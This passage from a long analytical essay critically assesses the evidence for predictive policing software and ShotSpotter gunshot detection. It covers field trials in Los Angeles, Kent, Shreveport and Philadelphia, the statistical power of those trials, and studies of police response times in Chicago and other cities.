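Geolitica did not respond to the findings, and it planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code. In Plainfield, Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had used the software "that often, if at all", and that the department had dropped it for that reason. The contract cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second.

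Geolitica's website, however, quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the prediction boxes and described a robbery 10 feet from a prediction. The patrol records don't support his claim about training officers. His account of the robbery may well be true, but with 80 predictions a day, a few such close matches were almost certain.

Plainfield may also have been a hard place to forecast. When the police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the software, the company warned that it might not work well in places with little crime. The Plainfield result is therefore weak evidence of how the product performed in a large city.

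### Comparisons with analysts and simple maps

In 2013, PredPol claimed on its website that its software had "predicted twice as much crime as experienced crime analysts". The claim appeared above a chart whose vertical axis had no units, as Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) pointed out. Mohler et al. (2015), a study whose authors included company executives, later reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst, as part of field trials that also tested whether the patrols reduced crime. Comparing the software with an analyst is the right kind of comparison, and these relative figures do not contradict the Plainfield result. If an analyst's boxes catch 3% of burglaries and the software's catch 6%, the software has predicted twice as many burglaries but still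 missed 94% of them.

Bryant and colleagues ran a more independent comparison for London's police in early 2015. Three commercial products and the police analysts' model forecast four types of theft and robbery in Reading and Slough for eight-hour shifts, flagging less than 1% of each town. Hit rates ranged from 8.7% to 17.7% in Reading and 4.0% to 10.1% in Slough. The index ranged from 11 to 23 in Reading and 5 to 10.5 in Slough.

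The companies took part under non-disclosure agreements, so the published report doesn't identify the products, and readers cannot tell whether the in-house model did better or worse than the others. In Reading, only the best and worst hit rates differed by more than chance could explain, and the results in Slough did not give a consistent ranking either. With only 748 crimes, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage. Most of the success in Reading came from forecasting pickpocketing and similar thefts around the central shops, and local officers could probably have forecast these without software.

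Researchers also disagree about how much the earthquake method adds. At Benbouzid's request, the seismologist David Marsan, whose work had inspired PredPol's algorithm, ran his own version on Chicago burglary data. In his best model, the boosts from recent crimes explained only 1.7% of later events. Nearly everything else came from the background rate, which an ordinary hot spot map already shows, and Marsan doubted that the method would outperform such a map. According to Benbouzid, George Mohler, one of the researchers behind PredPol, replied that the contribution of recent crimes varies from nothing to about half, depending on the city and the type of crime. Mohler also suspected that Marsan's version had too many parameters and was fitting noise, though he accepted that a simpler model may sometimes be better.

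Mohler's point about variation has some support. In *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018), a model of the same family correctly predicted more crimes in part of Bogotá over four weeks than a plain density map. A police force would therefore need to run the comparison on its own records before paying for the software.

### Patrol records in Los Angeles

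Los Angeles had far more patrol data than Plainfield, but the data were no better. The city's police used PredPol to forecast vehicle thefts and thefts from vehicles. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, reported that the department's main dashboard showed a 41% rise in patrol time in the forecast boxes from 2017 to 2018 and a 3% fall in vehicle crime.

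However, the inspectors found very different hours in PredPol's own tracking system. For the Devonshire area, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours of patrols in 2018 and PredPol's system showed 901. For Harbor, the dashboard showed 9 hours and PredPol's system showed 373. The dashboard relied on officers to enter a code when they reached a box and close it when they left. PredPol's system used the location of police cars, which caused other problems. The two boxes with the most recorded time in January 2019 both contained police facilities. Five "visits" lasted more than 10 hours, but the officers' logs showed them working elsewhere in the surrounding area.

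About 74% of that month's 24,247 visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The inspectors abandoned their more detailed analysis and drew no conclusion about whether PredPol reduced crime. They did not test the forecasts' accuracy, but the same faults would have undermined such a test too. Anyone excluding patrolled boxes, as The Markup did, would have had to decide whether a 20-second drive-past counts as a patrol, and would have got a different list from each system. The inspectors recommended that the department reconcile the two systems, keep its own buildings out of the boxes and look for independent evaluators.

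### Reported crime as the answer key

All these checks compare forecasts with police records, but many crimes are never reported to the police. The Markup cites a 2019 federal report in which only 41% of violent crime victims said they had told the police. Underreporting alone would not explain the forecasts' poor results if Plainfield's unreported robberies and assaults followed the same pattern as the reported ones. Counting them would then raise the share of predictions that were correct from 0.6% to about 1.4%, and the share of crimes that were predicted would stay at 14%.

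Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) suggests that people report more crime when they see the police as fair, and that people in poor neighbourhoods are less willing to report, though a later analysis found this only among men. But a 2012 federal report cited by The Markup found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than others to report crimes, so it is hard to know which way to correct the records. An area whose residents rarely call the police will appear to have little crime in both the training data and the test data, so the software can score well by predicting who calls the police.

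Patrols can deter crimes, but they can also add to the crime records. If officers find a crime that nobody would have reported, the forecast looks right, and the new record may lead to more patrols in the same place. This feedback is likely to be stronger for drug possession, which officers usually discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report. Neither this feedback nor deterrence can have had much effect in Plainfield, because officers visited so few boxes.

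Simulations don't easily avoid the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and applies the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood. The study lists both assumptions among its limitations.

Even reported crimes may be recorded with the wrong place or time. Bryant and colleagues cite research in which police records had the correct location for only 31% of robberies. The average error was 193 metres, slightly more than the width of The Markup's enlarged boxes. Times are less certain for crimes that victims discover later. In Reading and Slough, 91% of robberies could be placed within a single police shift, but only 45% of home burglaries could, because residents often didn't know when the burglar came. This uncertainty may partly explain why the burglary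 forecasts did so badly in Plainfield, but it is probably not the main reason, since dividing each uncertain crime among the possible shifts changed the English results only slightly.

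## Field trials of predictive policing

A forecast that predicts more crime than a simple map is useful only if police can then prevent some of that crime. Police departments have often cited local crime figures as evidence that they can. According to *What Works in American Policing*, a survey of the evidence by the think tank R Street, Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while it rose in the zones without the software, and the department expanded the software to the whole city. The other zones at least provided a comparison, but two zones can differ from the rest of a city by chance or because of whatever led police to choose them, and officers might have done just as well with an ordinary map.

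Random assignment removes the problem of choice. If a coin toss decides which places or days get the forecasts, other influences on crime, such as the weather or a new commander, affect both groups equally on average. The trial then measures the effect of whatever the coin decided, and that differed between the three main trials:

| Trial | What researchers assigned at random | With forecasts | Comparison |
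|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | 510 days across three divisions | Patrols of boxes chosen by PredPol's algorithm | Patrols of boxes chosen by an analyst |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Six districts | Overtime patrols of forecast blocks | Overtime patrols of recent crime clusters |
| Philadelphia, 2015–16 | 20 districts | Forecasts with one of three patrol responses | Ordinary policing without forecasts |

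The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials could show whether the software's map was better than an ordinary one, because both groups in each trial were supposed to get similar patrols. The Philadelphia trial compared forecasts plus a dedicated patrol car with ordinary policing, so it could not show whether the same car would have been as effective at hot spots from an ordinary map.

### Los Angeles and Kent

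The main evidence for PredPol comes from its own founders. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, tested the algorithm against police analysts in Los Angeles and in the English county of Kent. The paper discloses that five of its seven authors, including two co-founders of the company, held PredPol stock. The other two authors worked for the police forces.

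In Kent, the researchers tested only accuracy. The algorithm and an analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift in two divisions, and officers saw neither set, so patrols could not affect the result. Over 58 days, 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone fell in the algorithm's boxes and 6.8% in the analyst's. In Sevenoaks the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. In a similar test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they were 4.7% and 2.1%.

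This is good evidence that the algorithm beat those three divisions' analysts, and it supports PredPol's claim to predict about twice as much crime, at least in Southwest, but it is weaker evidence that police need the software. The Los Angeles analysts concentrated on the past week's crimes, while the algorithm used a whole year's, and 62% of its boxes in Southwest were still in the same place 30 days later. A plain map of the past year's crimes would have been similarly stable. The researchers cite tests on old records in which related models beat long-term maps, but this study compared the algorithm only with maps of the past three and seven days.

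In the field trial, the algorithm and an analyst each drew up a map every day, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers chose their own tactics and only had to spend spare time in the boxes marked on the map. The design is strong because the same officers worked the same streets for about 250 days with each kind of map.

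The paper's headline result is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. But the 7.4% does not come from comparing the two kinds of day. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line:

crimes that day = the division's usual level + slope × minutes of patrol in the boxes

On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). On analyst days, it was associated with 0.47 fewer (standard error 0.51). At average patrol levels of about 620 minutes a day, the algorithm estimate implies 7.4% less crime than with no patrols in the boxes, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 14%. The analyst estimate implies 3.5% less, with a range from an 11% fall to a 4% rise.

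Only one of these results is statistically significant, but they do not differ significantly from each other. The gap between the slopes is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.67, so chance could easily explain it. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website for rating programmes, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with analyst-based patrols. R Street also credits the software with reducing crime in Kent, where officers never used the forecasts.

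Another weakness of the slopes is that the map was chosen at random but the amount of patrol was not. Officers went to the boxes when they weren't answering calls, so they probably had less time to patrol on days with a lot of crime. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the three divisions, so an unrelated fall in crime over those months would look like an effect of the patrols.

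The claimed reduction of 4.3 crimes per division per week is also implausibly large. In Southwest, on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map instead, 46 crimes happened in the algorithm's boxes, or fewer than three a week. Preventing all of them would not have achieved the claimed reduction unless officers also deterred crime in the surrounding streets. On the 117 days when officers did patrol the algorithm's boxes, 38 crimes happened there, a drop of about half a crime a week that may be due to chance.

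The comparison that random assignment does protect is between total crime on the two kinds of day. Mohler and colleagues don't present it as a result, but their accuracy tables contain the totals:

| Division | Crimes on algorithm days | Per day | Crimes on analyst days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 in 62 days | 5.6 | 347 in 62 days | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 611 in 70 days | 8.7 | 732 in 82 days | 8.9 |
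| Southwest | 981 in 117 days | 8.4 | 986 in 117 days | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The trial therefore gives no real evidence that the software's map prevented more crime than the analysts' maps, but it does not rule out a modest advantage, such as the four points between 7.4% and 3.5%. If a patrol's effect lasted into the next day, some of the algorithm's benefit would have carried over into analyst days and hidden part of the difference. The researchers doubt this matters much, because earlier work suggests the effect of a visit lasts about two hours.

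They also projected that, compared with no patrols in the boxes, the software would save $17.3 million a year across Los Angeles and patrols using analysts' maps would save $8.2 million. Even on their own estimates, the software accounts for only about half of the $17.3 million.

### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own forecasting model with a grant from the National Institute of Justice. RAND, a research institute, published an evaluation by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood in 2014. The model used past crimes, calls about disorder, vandalism, juvenile arrests and whether residents were on probation or parole to estimate each block's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. The police map showed blocks with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red.

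The department said that its models predicted more than half of property crimes. When its analysts checked the final version against the second half of 2011, the coloured blocks contained 48% of these crimes, close to the claim. But the predicted probabilities were much too high, as only 25% of red blocks had a crime in a given month.

From June to December 2012, three districts sent overtime patrols to the coloured blocks, and three matched districts sent theirs to clusters of recent crimes. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing research, lists this trial as showing "no evidence of an effect" and the Los Angeles trial as "effective". But neither trial detected a difference in effectiveness between the software's map and an ordinary one.

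One possible explanation for Shreveport's result is that the police didn't carry out the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but they never did. In two of the forecast districts, which shared a command, pairs of officers exempt from routine calls stopped people for minor violations and asked residents about recent property crimes. In the third, officers working alone patrolled between calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Officers' hours on the programme fell from 1,144 in August to 410 in September because of leave, illness, injuries and a shortage of volunteers. RAND estimated that the forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less than the others, but part of the saving may have come from patrols that never happened.

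Such a trial cannot show what the forecasts would achieve with steady, well-organised patrols. But police did try the tool. The analysts delivered the maps as planned, and officers patrolled the coloured blocks. The trial measured what happened when an ordinary department had forecasts, a federal grant and a research team watching, and many buyers would have less support.

Even if police had carried out the patrols more fully, the trial might not have shown that the forecasts worked. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts with the more active command fell by an average of 35% relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant result. This is weak evidence that predictive policing works when police do it properly, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of one command over part of the trial, and picking out subgroups makes chance results more likely.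 The timing also fits poorly, since officers' hours had already collapsed in the fourth month. Both commands used the same kind of map, but the more active one had closer supervision and different tactics. Some of its officers told the researchers that they already knew where the hot spots were and that the focused patrols were the valuable part.

Deployers can blame almost any disappointing result on poor implementation unless someone defines proper use in advance. RAND recommended that both groups in future trials use the same tactics and level of effort, and differ only in the source of their maps.

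### Chicago's list of people

The same researchers evaluated a Chicago programme in which it was even less clear what police should do with a forecast. In 2013, the city's police sought to reduce shootings by compiling a Strategic Subject List of people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence and referring them to local commanders.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, because the names had not been chosen at random. It found no difference in the chance of being a victim of a shooting or homicide, but people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Matching is weaker than random assignment because it can account only for what the records contain. If the people on the list were already in more danger than their matches, the comparison could hide a real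 benefit.

The arrests do not show that the list identified the right people. Saunders and her co-authors suggested that police may have used it to find suspects in shootings that had already happened. If so, being on the list made an arrest more likely, however accurate the forecast was. A fair test would have kept the list from the officers who made the arrests, much as the Kent researchers kept their boxes from patrol officers.

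### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, set out to learn what police should do with a forecast once they have it. The National Institute of Justice paid for the trial. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the software, HunchLab, although the authors included a deputy police commissioner. (ShotSpotter bought HunchLab in 2018.)

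For each eight-hour shift, HunchLab picked three 500-foot squares in each district. The researchers randomly assigned the districts to four groups of five. In one group, officers only heard about the squares at roll-call. In two others, a dedicated car also patrolled the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The control districts continued their usual policing without the forecasts. The trial covered daytime property crime for three months in 2015 and then, after a new random assignment, evening violence for another three. A car can't spend a whole shift on one block, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjoining squares.

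With marked cars, property crime in these target areas was 31% lower than in the control districts. According to the paper's abstract, this approach "showed substantial benefits", but the 95% interval runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Under the researchers' model, there is about a one in five chance that the cars did not reduce crime. (The paper calls its p-value of 0.208 two-tailed, but the estimate and its spread fit a one-tailed value.) Here the outside evaluators themselves overstated their result in the abstract, although the body of the paper is more cautious.

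Violent crime was 56% higher in the roll-call districts than in the control districts, and 24% higher in the marked-car districts. Neither increase was significant, and the target areas in the five control districts had only 24 violent crimes in total. Anyone who credits marked cars with the 31% fall in property crime should, by the same standard, blame roll-call briefings for the 56% rise in violence. Chance is a much better explanation for the rise, and it may also explain the fall.

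Even if the fall was real, the trial could not show how much of it was due to the forecasts and how much to the car, because no district sent a marked car to squares that an analyst had chosen. Forecasts without a dedicated car did not seem to help. Property crime was 11% higher in the roll-call districts than in the control districts, though that difference could also easily have been due to chance.

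This was also not a fair test of HunchLab's accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. They had made the software pick three squares in every district, however quiet, and vary its choices slightly, because officers in another city had complained of boredom. Under these constraints, the target areas in the control districts covered about 7% of the land and had 14% of the property crime, twice as much as random areas would.

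Police did not fully carry out the programme in this trial either. Observers joined 101 patrols in the marked and unmarked cars, and for more than half of the shift, fewer than half of those cars were in their target areas. Arrests and breakdowns sometimes took a car off the road. The researchers counted those shifts anyway, an approach known as intention-to-treat analysis, because other police departments would have the same problems. This is the right approach for a police chief deciding whether to adopt the programme.

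### How large a fall must be to show up

Small trials can easily miss real effects. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, and Philadelphia's control districts show how low it can be. Over three months, their target areas had 11, 12, 22, 15 and 8 property crimes during the daytime shift. The average is 13.6 and the standard deviation is 5.3. Suppose that five other districts get marked cars and vary among themselves by the same amount. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

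5.3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 3.4 crimes per district.

With only ten districts, the difference must be at least 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is 7.8 crimes, or 57% of the average. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in crime, the true fall would have to be about 3.2 standard errors, or roughly 80%. The 31% fall that the researchers reported is about four crimes per district over three months.

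Grouping similar districts and adjusting for earlier crime would make the trial more sensitive, but chance variation in such small counts would still limit it. Even if all ten districts had the same underlying crime rate, the true fall in crime would have to exceed 40% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Taylor and Ratcliffe, in *Was the pope to blame?*, did a more detailed calculation for the forecast squares alone. A property crime happened there on 3.3% of shifts in the control districts and 1.3% in the districts with marked cars. The second rate is 60% lower, but the difference is between about 15 shifts with a crime and about six, out of 450 in each group. The trial had only a 14% chance of detecting a fall of that size according to the standard formula, or 25% according to a simulation.

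The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015, which kept the police from extending the property crime phase. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated that doubling the length of that phase would have made almost no difference, because it would have added more days from the same ten districts. Even a trial in a city the size of London, with 46 districts, would have had a statistical power of only 32% by the formula and 63% by simulation. Enlarging the patrolled squares to 15 times their original area would have raised power to 85% by the formula, assuming that crime rose in proportion and a single car remained just as effective. They accept that one car would in practice achieve less over a larger area.

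A null result from a low-powered trial is only weak evidence against a programme, but it is not evidence in favour. Taylor and Ratcliffe go too far when they describe the Philadelphia trial as one that "worked practically, but not statistically". They also cite a graph in which crime across the marked-car districts dipped below its usual range during the trial. The dip began before the patrols did, which they attribute partly to how they smoothed the data. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In the example above, a programme that truly reduced crime by 20% could reach significance only if chance made the reduction look nearly three times as large.

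The Shreveport trial had the same problem. Taylor and Ratcliffe quote the RAND researchers' estimate that it could detect only a drop in crime of 30% or more. Its result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but the trial would probably have missed a 7% reduction like the one PredPol's founders reported.

More recent work has not removed this limitation. *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025) provides an archive version of the Philadelphia study, but reanalysing the same data cannot add districts or crimes.

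Assigning days instead of districts, as in Los Angeles, is more promising. That trial included about 4,000 crimes, enough to detect a difference of around 9% between the two kinds of map. To detect a difference of 4% with 80% power, researchers would need nearly five times as many days. Los Angeles has 21 police divisions, so a citywide trial could collect that many days in about four months, or somewhat longer if crime rises and falls across the whole city at once. Adding days with no box patrols would also show what the patrols achieve. The city's police were still using PredPol in 2019, six years after the original trial ended, so they had time to run such a trial.

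## Comparisons of areas with and without gunshot sensors

None of the main studies of gunshot detection assigned sensors at random. Cities put them where shootings are most common, so researchers have to use other places or dates to estimate what would have happened without them. Most of these studies test whether police arrive sooner, solve more cases, or prevent shootings and deaths, not whether the alerts are accurate.

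### Chicago's response times after the shutdown

Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024. In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project, a research group led by the sociologist Robert Vargas, published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a map that compares police response times in the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. It covers Priority 1 calls, the most urgent 911 calls, except those about gunshots. In police beats that used to have sensors, the average response became 4.2 minutes faster.

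Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, called the result proof that "we're doing what works", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). He also told a press conference that the data had affirmed his decision, McDevitt (2026) reported in *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*.

But responses also became 2.0 minutes faster in beats that never had sensors, where there was nothing to switch off. A method called difference-in-differences allows for this by subtracting one change from the other:

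effect = change in treated areas − change in comparison areas = −4.2 − (−2.0) = −2.2 minutes

This comparison assumes that response times in both kinds of area would have changed by the same number of minutes if the sensors had stayed on, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. The areas don't otherwise have to be alike.

SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the headline figure included the citywide improvement, which is true. It also objected that the police beats with sensors were much more violent than the others. This alone matters less than the company suggests, because the method allows for different starting levels.

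Its objection about the seasons is more serious. The six months before the shutdown were mostly spring and summer, and the six months after were mostly autumn and winter. Crime in Chicago rises in summer, and probably rises most in the violent districts that had sensors, so the change to colder weather would have helped police more there. If so, the trends were not parallel and the estimate of 2.2 minutes is too high.

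The company's own monthly figures don't quite fit the summer crime explanation, though. From April to June 2024, responses in the sensor beats were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower than elsewhere, but there was almost no gap in July and August, when summer crime should also have slowed them. The figures don't fit Vargas's explanation well either, because the gap closed two months before the shutdown and responses in the sensor beats did not become much faster than elsewhere until December.

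The project's page also compares the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, which avoids most of the seasonal problem. Responses became 2.36 minutes faster in police beats that used to have sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere, a difference of about 1.3 minutes. SoundThinking had predicted that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, although it proposed comparing different months.

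Even the 1.3-minute difference may not be an effect of ShotSpotter. If calls took 20 minutes in the sensor beats and 10 minutes elsewhere, and police cut those times by 10% everywhere, calls would become two minutes shorter in the sensor beats and one minute shorter elsewhere. Subtracting one change from the other would make the extra minute look like an effect of the shutdown.

Vargas told WTTW News, in *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), that he left out gunshot calls because police records did not always distinguish ShotSpotter alerts from 911 calls. SoundThinking replied that he should have published the results both with and without them. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing whether alerts delayed police on other calls. But the mayor was claiming that the city was better off without ShotSpotter, and the comparison cannot show that because it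 omits the main benefit SoundThinking claims, which is faster arrival at gunfire.

The map's crime figures are even weaker evidence. Homicides fell by 32.1% in the former sensor beats, but the page doesn't give the change in beats without sensors. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that murders had fallen by nearly half in four years, both in Chicago and across the country. The figures do count against the warnings that violence would surge, the narrower point Vargas made to McDevitt.

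Vargas told WTTW News it was "clear" that ShotSpotter had wasted officers' time. He was more careful when he testified to the city council in June, saying, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. By then the mayor had been using the 4.2-minute figure for weeks. Vendors often claim success in the same way, by announcing the full improvement even though it started from a bad season and other areas improved too.

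### Delays to other emergency calls

A better study suggests that the effect may nevertheless run in the direction the map showed. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied the installation of the sensors rather than their removal. They found that, on calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

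Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts got sensors at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so some other event in a single month is less likely to explain the result. In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) estimated the delays at about one minute for dispatch and two minutes for arrival. They also found longer delays on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts were keeping officers busy.

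City Journal doubts that alerts could matter this much. In 2024, Chicago's police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 ShotSpotter alerts that had no matching 911 call. That is a reasonable doubt, but a small amount of extra work can cause long delays when nearly everyone is already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals,

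average wait = average job length × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy).

If a single server goes from being busy 80% of the time to 83%, the average wait rises by 22%. A police district, with its many officers, is more complicated, but the example shows that the published result is not absurd. The draft estimates that about 70 alerts a day took up 75 hours of officers' time, because police usually sent more than three officers to each one.

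The study has its own weaknesses. Chicago installed the sensors at about the same time as it opened new support centres, which relay alerts to dispatchers, and the centres may have changed how police worked. About 45% of the arrival times are missing, probably because officers forgot to report their arrival. The dispatch times are complete, so the dispatch result is more reliable. The arrival delay of about two minutes is still close to the 1.3 to 2.2 minute difference on Vargas's map, which gives the map some support that its design could not provide by itself.

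### Faster arrival at gunfire

SoundThinking's best evidence concerns the speed of response to gunfire. Most of the six studies it cites, which the company calls independent, found that police responded faster to alerts than to 911 calls.

The largest is the federally funded study of Kansas City and Chicago. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used GPS records from patrol cars to time officers from when they came within 500 metres of the reported gunfire until they stopped:

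| | After an alert | After a 911 call |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, shots fired | 267 seconds | 391 seconds |
| Kansas City, non-fatal shootings | 428 seconds | 383 seconds |
| Kansas City, fatal shootings | 140 seconds | 418 seconds |
| Chicago, shots fired | 139 seconds | 149 seconds |
| Chicago, non-fatal shootings | 85 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Chicago, fatal shootings | 63 seconds | 60 seconds |

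Officers also stopped closer to the reported location after an alert, which suggests that a precise location saves them some searching. In Chicago, however, it saved only about 10 seconds at best. Police also learn of gunfire sooner from an alert, an advantage these times don't include. In Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, Piza says that in Kansas City the alert came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call.

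Durham, North Carolina, began a one-year pilot of gunshot sensors in December 2022. On the day the sensors went live, the city's police also began to treat gunshot reports everywhere as more urgent. To separate the effects of the two changes, Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, compared the sensor area with the rest of the city, where only the priority had changed. They found that the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes more in the sensor area, and that the 90th-percentile response time there fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the rest of the city.

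The company also cites Chicago police data for 2019 to 2024, in which officers reached gun violence about 2.4 minutes faster after an alert alone than after a 911 call alone. This figure is less reliable because officers often fail to log their arrival. Discussing similar averages, the criminologist David Buil-Gil told South Side Weekly that nobody knows whether this happens more often after alerts or after calls.

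Still, evidence from several cities shows that ShotSpotter usually gets police to gunfire a minute or two faster. In Chicago, it may also have delayed responses to other urgent calls by a similar amount, and those calls are far more numerous.

### Evidence, solved cases and shootings

Police who arrive sooner should collect more evidence, and in Kansas City they apparently did. Piza and colleagues compared streets with sensors to a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other streets in the city whose past crime trends matched. Officers collected 30.4% more ballistic evidence in the sensor area than in the control. They also recovered 11.2% more guns, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

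However, ballistic evidence also rose by 29.7% in the surrounding streets, which had no sensors. The researchers call this a diffusion of benefits, meaning that the programme helped neighbouring areas too. That could have happened if, for example, officers searched more carefully throughout that part of the city. But since the rise was equally large without sensors, something else could also have caused both increases.

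The extra evidence did not lead police to solve more cases. Piza and colleagues found no rise in clearance, the share of crimes that police solve, in either city. In Durham, Cook and Soliman found that when residents had called 911 about gunfire, ShotSpotter made police no more likely to make an arrest, find a witness or collect evidence, which surprised them given the faster responses. ShotSpotter did help by revealing shootings that nobody had reported. Alerts without a 911 call brought police to 7 of the 29 incidents with an arrest and 71 of the 145 in which they collected evidence.

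The sensors also did not reduce the number of people shot in Kansas City. Residents made 22.2% fewer 911 calls about shots fired in the sensor area than in the control, but this could mean either that there was less gunfire or that people relied on the sensors to report it. In Durham, residents called at about the same rate as before.

In Chicago, the sensor areas had on average 15.6 more fatal shootings and 77.5 more non-fatal shootings than their controls over the study period. This does not show that the sensors caused the shootings, because the city had put them in its most violent districts, leaving the researchers few equally violent streets to use as controls. An imperfect match could hide a modest benefit, but Topper and Ferrazares, who used a different method, also found no significant change in the number of victims of gun violence or in the share of gun crimes that police solved.

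In a 2026 study of Detroit, Davis and colleagues compared areas that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that got them in October 2022. Because the police eventually chose both groups, the two are probably more alike than sensor areas and the rest of a city. Relative to the later areas, violent crime fell by 6.5% in the early areas and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

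The Detroit study concludes that the technology "reduces violent crime", but its evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. If sensors had no effect, each result this strong would still occur up to one time in ten, and the study tested several outcomes. It also found no significant change in clearance or in police travel times. The travel-time finding is compatible with the delays in Chicago, because travel times exclude the wait for a free officer, which accounted for about half of the Chicago delay.

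The study most favourable to SoundThinking is by Dennis Mares and Andrew Buettner and covers Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Mares also wrote the police guide to gunshot detection. According to the company, aggravated assaults and homicides fell by 24% in the sensor area, with about 87 fewer assaults. Mares and Buettner estimated that this saved society $5 million to $8 million a year, at an annual cost of $230,000 to $350,000.

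The study used a comparison area, but only one area had sensors, so anything else that changed there after August 2021 would count as an effect of the sensors. The savings depend almost entirely on the fall in assaults, so they have the same weakness. SoundThinking names the federal agency that funded two of its six studies but does not say who paid for this one. Readers should know who did before calling it independent.

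The company also cites the Winston-Salem study as evidence of faster response, because dispatch took 1.5 minutes for alerts and 2.6 for citizens' reports. Those figures don't include the time officers took to arrive. Police finished their investigations in under 11 minutes after an alert and about 30 after a citizen's report. The company lists this as an improvement, but officers also finish quickly when they find nothing.

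Cook and Soliman refused to make a claim about crime in Durham, and the shooting counts support that decision. The pilot area had 247 shootings with injuries from 2019 to 2022, or about 62 a year, and 52 during the pilot. A deployer could have announced a fall of 16%. But a count of that size typically varies by about eight a year by chance alone, so a fall of 10 is unremarkable.

### Deaths on either side of a district border

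A sensor network could save lives even if it prevented no shootings. Chicago's police carry tourniquets and know how to stop severe bleeding, so a victim might survive because an officer arrived a minute sooner.

It is hard to find shooting victims who differ only in whether there were sensors nearby. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare people on either side of a border that determines who gets the treatment. Two people shot a few streets apart are likely to be similar and may go to the same hospital, even if only one of them is in a district with sensors. Researchers estimate how the death rate changes with distance from the border on each side, then compare the two rates at the border. If the rate is 17% just outside the sensor district and 15% just inside, the estimated effect is a drop of two percentage points.

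Comparing survival on either side of a sensor border works only if nothing else that affects survival changes there. In Chicago, the borders also separate police commands, and the new support centres opened at about the same time as the sensors were installed. Records from before the installation help, because the sensors cannot have caused a gap in survival that already existed.

Days before the shutdown, researchers at the University of Chicago's Crime Lab published an estimate of this kind in a newspaper article and shared their code. The Crime Lab's page for the article, *Researchers: ShotSpotter helps gunshot victims receive rapid first aid* (2024), presents it as new data for a debate that had focused on solving crime. According to a Chicago Tribune editorial that the Star Tribune reprinted as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), the death rate was about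 four percentage points lower on the side with sensors. The sensor districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, so that difference would be about 85 lives a year.

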